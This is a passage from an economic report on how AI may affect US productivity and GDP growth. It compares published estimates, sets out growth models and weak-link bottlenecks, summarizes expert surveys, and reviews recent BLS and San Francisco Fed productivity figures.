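The middle two figures are still large, about 0.75 and 1.2 percentage points a year. They also depend on the experiment's results applying to all exposed work, much of which is done by clerks and salespeople rather than consultants. Merali found much smaller and statistically insignificant gains on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But participants could only use a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so current AI agents would probably do better.

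### The main estimates on one scale

Some economists estimate AI's effect on TFP and others its effect on labor productivity, which is larger because it includes the effect of extra capital. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, multiply a TFP gain by about 1.5 to get the long-run gain in labor productivity. The OECD estimates both, and its figures imply nearly the same ratio. The table multiplies by 1.5 wherever an estimate covers only TFP. For CBO and Acemoglu, it uses their own GDP figures, since neither assumes that AI changes hours worked by much. All figures are in percentage points a year.

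| Estimate | Horizon | Published figure | Measure | As labor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 2026–2036 | 0.1 | TFP, nonfarm business | 0.1 |
| Acemoglu, 2025 | ten years | 0.07 | TFP | 0.1 |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton), September 2025 | to 2035 | 0.15 | TFP | 0.2 |
| Goldman Sachs, July 2026 | peak year, about 2034 | 0.6 | productivity | 0.6 |
| Anthropic, early 2026, with bottlenecks | ten years | 0.6–0.8 | labor productivity | 0.6–0.8 |
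| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | ten years | 0.7 | TFP | 1.0 |
| Haskel, 2026 | long run | up to 1.0 | labor productivity | up to 1.0 |
| Anthropic, early 2026, without bottlenecks | ten years | 1.0–1.2 | labor productivity | 1.0–1.2 |
| OECD economists, 2026 | ten years | up to 0.9 | TFP | up to 1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | ten years after wide adoption | 1.5 | labor productivity | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | ten years | 1.8 | labor productivity | 1.8 |
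| Merali, December 2025 | ten years | 1.8 | TFP | 2.7 |

In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI could raise US labor productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year over the ten years after businesses widely adopt it. They examined 13 kinds of work activity in more than 900 occupations and assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where at least half of the tasks were exposed to AI. Goldman's forecast of AI's actual contribution to US GDP growth was much lower, at 0.4 percentage points by 2034, because adoption takes time.

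The bank's more recent work also points to a larger effect from AI in the 2030s. Goldman Sachs (2025) expects potential GDP to grow about 2.1 percent a year from 2025 to 2029 and faster after that as AI adds to growth. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Goldman compared AI with the personal computer, whose contribution to productivity growth peaked at about 0.6 percentage point in its twelfth year. If AI followed the same path from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its contribution would peak around 2034.

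Aghion and Bunel estimate AI's effect in two ways. The first compares AI with earlier technologies. If AI matches the digital boom in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s, it adds about 0.8 point a year to productivity growth, and if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, about 1.3 points. The second uses Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the research on each input, and gives a median of 0.68 point of TFP growth a year, ten times his result. Reaching that median takes large changes to several inputs at once. For example, 40 percent exposure, a 40 percent cost saving and AI being profitable in four-fifths of exposed tasks would give about 7 percent over ten years. They repeated the range of 0.8 to 1.3 points in a later Arab News op-ed, *Ignore the doomsayers*.

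The top of the OECD range has risen since the first version. A 2024 paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 point a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 point to labor productivity growth. In 2025 the team extended the work to the G7 countries under slow, medium and fast adoption. SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers, summarizes the results as 0.4 to 1.3 points of labor productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries such as Italy and Japan that have less finance and technology. The newest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries and finds a gain of up to 0.9 point in TFP growth. That is roughly equivalent to 1.3 points of labor productivity growth, so it is probably close to the fast-adoption case. The 0.9 in the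 2024 paper was for labor productivity.

In the abstract of a talk published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, Jonathan Haskel estimates that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US labor productivity growth. Haskel, who commented on CBO's TFP methods at its October 2025 advisers' meeting, extrapolates from investment in software, research and other intangible assets rather than from the tasks AI can do.

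Anthropic had its chatbot Claude review 100,000 of its own conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional with and without AI. By these estimates, the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and AI saves around 80 percent of that time. Anthropic weighted each task by its share of US wages and assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the sample. Like Merali, it doesn't adjust for the share of tasks where using AI is profitable, and it assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years. Unlike Merali, it measures each gain as a logarithm, which is the right measure when spending shares stay constant. The result is an additional 1.8 points of labor productivity growth a year, or 1.1 points of TFP growth. Since a fivefold speedup has a logarithm of 1.6, the tasks behind this result can make up only about a tenth of wages.

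Anthropic has since lowered the figure twice. The Decoder reports that counting the attempts on which Claude fails lowers it to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and allowing for essential tasks AI can't speed up brings it down further, to between 0.6 and 0.8.

For a rough comparison, these estimates can replace the 0.1 point that AI adds to growth in CBO's forecast. Added to the 1.7 percent that CBO would project without AI, Arnon's estimate would bring growth to 1.9 percent, Anthropic's lowest range to 2.3 to 2.5 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's estimate to 2.7 percent. Only the top of the OECD range, Goldman's 2023 figure, Anthropic's original estimate and Merali's would bring growth to the White House's 3.0 percent, and each assumes fast or universal adoption. These sums are probably too high, because AI may partly replace the gains from older technologies that are already in CBO's 25-year average.

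### Reorganized work and new tasks

The task lists describe how people work now. Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks from a US government database of occupations, and the formula estimates how much cheaper those same tasks become. But *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a RAND paper by Sytsma (2025), describes how little electricity did for factories that fitted it into their existing way of working. Factories had electric motors by the 1890s, but at first they only used them to replace steam engines. Productivity growth picked up only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around machines that could be placed anywhere.

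Defenders of the low estimates can accept this and reply that it takes too long to matter for a ten-year forecast, since electricity took about thirty years. Goldman's comparison with the personal computer suggests a shorter delay, with significant gains after eight years. Goldman attributes that delay to expensive components, to applications like the internet that were worth little until many people used them, and above all to the work of reorganizing businesses. The first two seem less of an obstacle for AI, which reaches most workers through computers they already have. If only reorganization delays the gains from AI, a good part of them could come within CBO's forecast window, which runs to 2036.

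New tasks are harder to count because no existing list includes them. A list made in 1985, for example, would not have included website design. Arnon leaves out new products, new tasks and changes in quality. Acemoglu's estimate is based on automating existing tasks and helping people with them, and he notes that some new tasks, such as manipulating people online, could have negative value for society. Estimates by historical analogy avoid the problem because the gains from electricity and computers included every new product that came with them. But economists choose which technologies to compare with, and they naturally choose ones that worked. The digital boom also faded after about nine years.

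### Better models

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the low estimates count only what recent models such as GPT-4 can do. This is probably the most serious objection to Acemoglu's estimate. His exposure figure comes from a 2023 study, and both experiments behind his 27 percent used early models. Anthropic's estimate also assumes that models stay as they were in 2025, so the company calls it a possible lower bound.

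Jones and Tonetti give a reason to think this omission is large. When machines get steadily cheaper, a company switches a task from a worker to a machine once the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterward, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person. They estimate that machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labor.

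In Acemoglu's case, AI takes over work worth 4.6 percent × 57 percent, or 2.6 percent of GDP. If AI then improves at their rate, 5 points a year faster than people would have, it adds 0.026 × 5 = 0.13 point to annual TFP growth, about twice Acemoglu's total. With 40 percent exposure and AI profitable to use in half of the exposed tasks, the same calculation gives 0.57 point. AI models may be improving faster than the machines in the historical record, which would make these figures too low. Neither figure includes the effect of AI speeding up research, which can produce far higher growth.

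Arnon partly answers the objection by letting savings grow from 25 to 40 percent. Exposure also rises in that forecast, but only because the industries that use AI most are growing faster than the rest of the economy. Better models could also expose more tasks. A model that can carry out a whole project using other software has more uses than the chatbots that Eloundou and colleagues assessed.

### Bottlenecks

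The tasks that AI can't speed up limit how much faster a whole job can get. Suppose AI does 24 hours of a 40-hour week's work five times as fast. The week's work then takes 20.8 hours (4.8 plus the unchanged 16), so the worker is 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the work would still take 16 hours, and the worker would be 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic found that software developers use Claude to write and test code but hardly at all to supervise other engineers, and that teachers use it to plan lessons but not to keep order in a classroom.

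As AI makes some services cheap, a larger share of spending across the economy can go to things AI can't improve, such as haircuts and nursing, which slows average productivity growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Filippucci and colleagues include it in their model, and their 2024 version counts it as a separate loss.

This argument is mainly a problem for the high estimates. The formula is close to exact when AI saves 27 percent on a twentieth of all tasks, because spending shares barely change. But if AI nearly triples output on a fifth of all tasks, the result depends mostly on bottlenecks. Merali's estimate is 20 percent, compared with 7.8 percent if the mix of tasks is fixed. Anthropic's correction for bottlenecks reduced its estimate by about a third. Some bottleneck tasks require a person to be physically present or to take legal responsibility, which weakens the optimists'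 reply that better models will take over those tasks too.

### Time saved that doesn't become output

Every version of the formula assumes that businesses turn saved time into lower costs or more output. If an employee finishes a report two hours early but stays until the end of the workday without doing anything more, paid hours and output don't change, so neither does productivity in official statistics. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman had found gains of about 30 percent in two uses of AI, but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy.

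People are also poor judges of how much time they save. Sytsma cites an experiment in which AI slowed down experienced software developers on realistic projects, although they believed it had made them faster. Anthropic's estimate is more exposed to this problem than Acemoglu's. Claude has no information about what happens after a conversation ends, including the time people spend checking and fixing its work. By contrast, the call center study behind Acemoglu's 27 percent measured how many problems workers solved per hour.

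Some of the loss happens when people edit what AI produces. In Merali's experiment, graders gave the strongest models more than 6 points out of 7 on analytical tasks when the models worked alone. People who used AI averaged about 4.35 points whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. Participants with the best models therefore made the models' work worse. This suggests that current models could produce a larger gain than the one measured, and that businesses will get it only if they change who does the work and who checks it.

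The usual reply is that competition eventually forces the change. A firm that can do the same work in fewer hours will cut its prices, take on more clients or hire fewer people, and its rivals will have to follow. Goldman's economists also expect workers to spend some of the freed time on new tasks. This is a good argument about the long run, but it leaves the timing open. If the adjustment takes ten years instead of five, the formula could predict the size of the gain correctly, but most of the gain would come after CBO's forecast ends.

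## Forecasts in which AI raises growth far above 3 percent

Task-based estimates describe a one-time gain, after which growth returns to roughly its old rate. Forecasts of 10 or 30 percent growth a year assume that AI can do most kinds of work, including research. Such an economy could use its output to build more AI workers, which could find ways to make later ones cheaper and better, so the growth rate would keep rising.

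The theory behind these forecasts is fairly standard, but economists and AI researchers disagree about how much work AI will take over, how soon, and how much the work left to people would limit overall growth.

### Building workers out of output

Investment normally has diminishing returns because workers are scarce. A delivery company with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van. If the vans drove themselves, twenty of them would deliver twice as much as ten, and the company could spend the profits on twenty more.

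If machines did all the work in the economy, output would be proportional to capital, and growth would follow a simple formula:

growth = (share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital) − depreciation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses round numbers for the United States, with 20 percent of output invested, $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and 5 percent yearly depreciation. If those numbers still held after full automation, growth would be 0.20 × (1/2.50) − 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 percent a year. Replacing every worker with machines of today's quality would therefore only match the White House forecast.

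Much faster growth requires each dollar of capital to produce more. The formula gives growth of 11 percent a year if output per dollar doubles and 27 percent if it quadruples. The high forecasts therefore depend on research improving machines quickly.

### The condition for runaway growth

Growth economists describe research with an equation for the production of ideas:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

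- R is the amount spent on research.
- Q is the stock of ideas so far.
- λ measures how much extra research spending helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- φ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is negative if ideas get harder to find.
- q is a constant.

Dividing by Q gives the growth rate of ideas, q × R^λ ÷ Q^(1−φ). Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier research, which makes the growth rate qR ÷ Q³, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

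Human researchers can't multiply that fast, but AI researchers might, because an economy can buy more of them as it grows. Suppose that 1 percent more ideas eventually makes output per person ε percent larger, and that research gets a fixed share of output. Research spending then rises by ε percent too, which is enough to sustain a stock of ideas ε × λ ÷ (1−φ) percent larger. Growth feeds on itself without limit if that is more than the 1 percent that started the process:

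Φ = ε × λ ÷ (1−φ) > 1

With Jones and Tonetti's values, ε has to be more than 3. Automation raises ε because ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so an idea is worth more when machines do more of the work.

If Φ is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, and growth per person settles at Φ × n ÷ (1−Φ), where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that Φ is 0.95 if AI continues the pattern of automation in American private business since 1950, and 2.06 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

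Because 0.95 is so close to the threshold of 1, small changes in the formula's inputs matter a great deal. Raising capital's long-run share of income from 36 to 38 percent would push Φ past 1. With Φ at 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, economic growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year, although getting there would take a very long time. With population growth of 0.1 percent, the rate CBO projects after the next decade, the same formula gives 1.9 percent.

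### When the slowest tasks limit output

The main argument against explosive growth is that tasks depend on each other. A restaurant with an infinitely fast kitchen still serves only as many tables as its waiters can handle. Economists call such tasks weak links, and describe them with this production function:

Y = (sum over tasks of α × y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y is the output of each task, α is its weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

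Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that two groups of tasks each account for half of all costs. The function simplifies to:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Both groups start with an output of 1, so Y is 1. AI then takes over the first group.

- If a rises to 10, Y rises to 1.82.
- If a rises to 100, Y rises to 1.98.
- If a becomes infinite, because AI does these tasks for nothing, Y rises to 2.

Free and unlimited automation of half of all tasks therefore only doubles output. More generally, if AI does tasks that make up a share s of costs, and does them at no cost, output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

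The example keeps b at 1, so nobody who loses a job in the first group moves to the second. If labor does all the work at the start and everyone who loses a job moves to the second group, that group's output also doubles, and the exponent becomes 1 ÷ (1−σ). The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes after AI automates half of all tasks at no cost.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to the other half |
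|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The gain is finite whenever σ is below 1, but it isn't always small. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 and leave the other tasks unchanged. By their estimate, doing all of today's software work at no cost would raise GDP by less than 2 percent. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP, and doing all of it at no cost would raise GDP by a little under 20 percent, or by nearly 80 percent if the displaced workers found other jobs.

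The choice of σ matters even more, and the evidence for a low value is decent. Most estimates of how easily businesses substitute capital for labor are below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ can't be higher than these estimates. They also point out that the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen.

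Other economists use higher values of σ. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 0.5 and notes that some estimates are above 1. Past evidence is also an uncertain guide, because an AI that can learn any office job is probably a closer substitute for a worker than a spreadsheet was.

Weak links also stop limiting growth once AI can do them. If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks, a σ of 0.3 would let the economy become about 3.6 times larger before growth slowed to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If machines eventually did everything, growth would become explosive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) concludes that growth speeds up only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

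### What the models produce

Jones and Tonetti simulate both of their cases with goods production and research automated together. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. In this case, the paths look the same for the next 75 years whether or not people keep some tasks forever.

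If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income then becomes infinite before 2060, at which point the model no longer describes an actual economy. Growth is faster still in a later version. In Jones's fastest scenario it reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones considers, and mainly for that reason expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

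The fast case already fits the data badly. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, but real GDP grew an average of 2.6 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, and much of that growth came from a growing labor force.

The historical pattern also has a weakness, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to list the tasks machines had taken over in each decade and estimate the dates. From these answers they conclude that, in private business, machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, less than the 5 points or more they have given elsewhere. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap would shrink to as little as 0.1 points. The result about weak links is less sensitive to errors in these estimates, since it depends mostly on σ.

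*GATE* (2025), a more detailed model from the research group Epoch AI, centers on computing power. Spending on chips, data centers and AI research determines how much effective computing power the economy has. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each one. That raises output, and people invest part of the increase in more computing power. Users can change the assumptions, including the elasticity of substitution, the cost of expanding quickly and the limits set by energy or land. They can also choose whether displaced workers move to other tasks or leave the labor force, which is the difference between the two columns in the table above.

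Two simplifications in *GATE* raise its projected growth. By default, a planner who knows how AI will develop chooses investment for the whole society, whereas real investors have to guess and can lose money. Epoch AI expects the model's optional uncertainty setting to reduce investment and slow automation. The model also does not account for shortages of training data. But it also leaves out all technical progress unrelated to AI and the creation of new tasks, which lowers projected growth.

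The forecast by Korinek and colleagues is probably the most useful one to compare with a ten-year budget forecast, because it ends in 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September. Its three scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it saves.

| Scenario | Effect on GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher than without AI |
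| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher |
| Extreme | 32 percent higher, with growth of 15 percent a year |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their three scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. With the median answers as inputs, the model produces results close to the substantial scenario.

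Automated research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still needs people to do physical work such as running experiments, and extra ideas accumulate slowly. Growth of 15 percent comes instead from AI taking over existing work very quickly. Korinek and colleagues think they may be underestimating the research effect, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they end their projections at 2030.

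### What economists and forecasters expect

The best survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half the AI experts came from AI companies and half from policy organizations. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

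Participants first forecast growth with everything taken into account, then under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. They also gave each scenario a probability. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13 percent chance, and the public gave it 18 percent.

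The table shows each group's median forecast of annual real GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All four groups expect more growth than CBO, by roughly half a percentage point in the late 2020s and by more in the 2040s. None expects growth close to 10 percent, even with rapid AI progress, but the uncertainty is wide. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' ranges into one distribution, which gives a one in ten chance that growth will exceed 4.6 percent a year in the late 2020s. With rapid AI progress, that one in ten threshold is 6.4 percent in the late 2020s and 8.4 percent in the late 2040s.

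Economists most often attributed their forecasts to slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars, and limits on energy, chips and data centers. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, when AI and robots would have been able to do most work for about fifteen years. Weak links would not explain growth of only 3.5 percent either, because few would be left. Economists may doubt that laws and customs would let AI do the work, or they may have trouble imagining growth rates outside modern experience. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3 percent seems to follow more naturally from the scenario.

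The sample is small and may not be typical. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, although weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference to the results.

O'Neill and colleagues think low and high forecasts differ because AI researchers expect machines to match people at almost any intellectual task, while most economists don't. The survey by Karger and colleagues only partly supports this. They found that differences over long-run growth came mainly from beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how capable AI would become. Cunningham had argued the opposite. If Karger and colleagues are right, better AI models will not by themselves bring the forecasts together.

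### How soon, and what AI progress in 2026 settles

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more once AI automates research and then all other work. At 30 percent a year, an economy doubles in under three years and is almost fourteen times as large after ten.

Ege Erdil, who helped build *GATE*, also thinks AI could eventually replace human labor, but has expected it to take longer. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers an undated discussion recorded before the latest advances, gives Erdil's median date for US growth above 5 percent a year as 2055 to 2060. Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI, expected it between 2035 and 2040. Erdil expected a later date because AI still failed at simple tasks that depended on context, and common sense and physical skills seemed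 harder to build than mathematics or coding.

By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The two dates are for different events, but an economy is unlikely to automate all work fifteen years before its growth passes 5 percent, so Erdil probably now expects that growth much sooner. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) also reports Erdil's odds of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development until it is better than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance of this before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts it above 50 percent. They agreed that the difference is small compared with how unusual either number is.

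Events in 2026 explain much of the shift. In November, the Claude model and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, adds that models now finish software tasks that would take a professional a full day. In the survey's slow scenario, AI would do half of such freelance jobs by 2030, so progress in software has moved ahead of that scenario within a year of the survey. The economists would probably give the scenario less than a 39 percent chance today.

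These results show that AI can do original research at the highest level in at least one field, so automated research is no longer just an assumption in growth models. They are much weaker evidence about how fast GDP will grow, because mathematics has almost none of the weak links that slow other research. A proof needs no laboratory, factory or patients, and a computer can check it, whereas a new battery has to survive thousands of charging cycles before anyone can sell it. Jones makes a related point that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

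They also do not show that AI can do most ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be real progress on physical work, but wiring a house is much harder.

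Evidence on a few other questions would be more informative about growth than another famous proof. One is whether spending on AI rises as a share of income as AI gets cheaper, which would suggest a higher σ than spending on computers did. Another is how quickly AI shortens research that depends on physical experiments. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he still thinks the effect on growth will look modest for a decade or two. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes the published version of Jones's essay.

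### The most likely path and the average over all paths

A forecaster can believe that explosive growth is possible and still project 1.8 percent. The table gives an example with invented probabilities. It uses CBO's growth rate, the White House's, and the 15 percent that Korinek and colleagues reach in their extreme scenario, here assumed to last a decade.

| Path | Probability | Growth a year | Size after ten years, from 100 |
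|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 80 percent | 1.8 percent | 120 |
| White House | 15 percent | 3.0 percent | 134 |
| Extreme | 5 percent | 15 percent | 405 |
| Average over all three | – | 2.6 percent | 136 |

The most likely growth rate and the median are both 1.8 percent. The average is 2.6 percent, although none of the three paths has that rate. The average size of the economy is 136, which corresponds to growth of 3.1 percent a year rather than 2.6 percent because compounding gives the fastest path even more influence.

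RAND simulated an economy in which AI only assists people and one in which it can replace them completely. Across many runs with different assumptions, full replacement added a median of 2.6 percentage points a year to GDP growth. The average was higher, at 3.8 points, because a minority of runs had very fast growth.

CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so an extreme path with a small probability hardly affects its forecast. If growth on the extreme path in the table were 30 percent instead of 15, the median would still be 1.8 percent, but the average would rise to 3.4 percent and the average size of the economy to 185. Most of the increase over CBO's path would then come from one guess about an outcome with a 5 percent chance. If CBO forecast the average instead, Congress would set taxes and spending using a number that changed with that guess, and the extra revenue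 would most likely not arrive.

CBO's allowance for AI also excludes the new abilities that all of these fast scenarios require. Its published ranges cover only the middle two-thirds of outcomes, so they leave out the highest sixth, which matters most to someone deciding how to prepare for rapid automation.

A central forecast is reasonable only if the extreme paths are unlikely. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20 percent, so the median path for the next few years doesn't include one, though it would under Kokotajlo's odds. The thirty-year forecast is more vulnerable to this problem because it covers more time. If Erdil is right that full automation is as likely as not by 2040, the median path to 2056 probably includes it, and 1.7 percent a year would no longer be a central estimate.

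## What the productivity data show so far

Since 2022, output per hour has grown about a percentage point a year faster than it did just before the pandemic. AI accounts for little of that pickup so far. Heavier investment and more intensive use of existing workers and machines account for more of it, and data revisions may erase part of it.

### The latest figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes output per hour for the nonfarm business sector every quarter. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, covers the third quarter of 2026.

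| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 percent |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 percent |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 percent |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 percent |

In his think tank paper, Philip Luck of CSIS makes a starker comparison, between productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4 percent since 2022. But growth was unusually weak in the years before the pandemic, and today's pace is close to the average since 1947.

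Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, as output grew 4.9 percent and hours didn't change. A month earlier, before it had new output data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, BLS had estimated productivity growth at 3.6 percent. The revision raised growth over four quarters to 2.4 percent, from the 2.1 percent reported in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That increase of 0.3 percentage point is three times CBO's yearly allowance for AI.

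Real GDP grew at an annual rate of only 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 2.1 percent over four quarters, according to *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), a September briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Growth was much stronger in the third quarter, when output from nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP, grew 4.9 percent and contributed roughly 3.7 points to annualized GDP growth.

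If the recent productivity pace lasted, GDP would grow by roughly 2.1 percent a year. Productivity in the whole economy has tended to grow about three-quarters as fast as in private business, so 2.4 percent growth in private business implies 1.8 percent overall, and growth in the workforce adds 0.3 point. By this rough estimate, CBO's GDP growth forecast of 1.8 percent would be about 0.3 point too low and the White House's 3.0 percent about 0.9 point too high.

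### Adjusting for busier workers and machines

Suppose a bakery gets a rush of orders. It runs its ovens for twelve hours a day instead of eight, and its staff work faster. The bakery sells more bread with the same ovens and only slightly more paid hours, so its total factor productivity (TFP) rises. The gain disappears when the rush ends, because the bakery hasn't found a better way to bake.

The San Francisco Fed publishes a TFP series that tries to remove this effect, using a method that the economists Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball published in 2006. Statisticians can't observe how hard people work or how long machines run each day, but they can observe the average workweek. A firm that wants more from its existing staff and equipment usually does everything at once, lengthening shifts, speeding up work and running machines for longer. The method therefore uses changes in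 the workweek in each industry to estimate the changes in effort and machine time that nobody records. Adding up the industries gives growth in utilization, and then:

utilization-adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilization

Luck reports that adjusted TFP grew 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5 percent. In the August update of the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, adjusted TFP fell 0.42 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. The table gives annualized growth rates for the business sector, in percent.

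| Measure | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.0 |
| TFP | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 | 1.1 |
| Utilization | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 1.5 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 | −0.4 |

Output per hour grew 2.0 percent. Higher utilization contributed 1.5 percentage points of that growth, and additional capital and a more skilled workforce contributed about 0.9. Technology, which this series measures as growth in total factor productivity (TFP) minus the change in utilization, subtracted 0.4 points because the estimated rise in utilization was larger than the whole rise in TFP.

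A number this low is open to doubt, because technology rarely gets worse and a series that swings from 2.35 to −2.19 percent within a year is very noisy. The method also relies on past business cycles, when a longer workweek meant strong demand and heavily used machines. If employers now lengthen shifts because they can't find new workers, the series could show a rise in effort that never happened. The San Francisco Fed notes that the quarterly version leaves out some corrections in the original method, including one for imperfect competition.

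Li calculates that adjusted TFP grew 0.7 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, faster than the 0.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 but slower than the 2 percent during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004.

### Why CBO can see faster TFP growth

CBO's director may have been describing the same data when he said in October that the agency had detected an increase in TFP. The San Francisco Fed's TFP series without the utilization adjustment grew 1.1 percent over the latest four quarters. Even the adjusted series has grown slightly faster since 2023 than before. The figures of 0.07 and −0.42 percent each cover a single year and are adjusted for utilization.

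CBO also handles utilization differently, using a 25-year average in which busy and slack years mostly offset each other. It therefore doesn't need to estimate effort quarter by quarter, but a burst of utilization raises the average until slack years offset it. The recent data move the average very little whether or not they reflect higher utilization. An increase of 0.2 point lasting three and a half years would raise an equally weighted average by about 0.03 point.

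### Is this 1996 or 2009?

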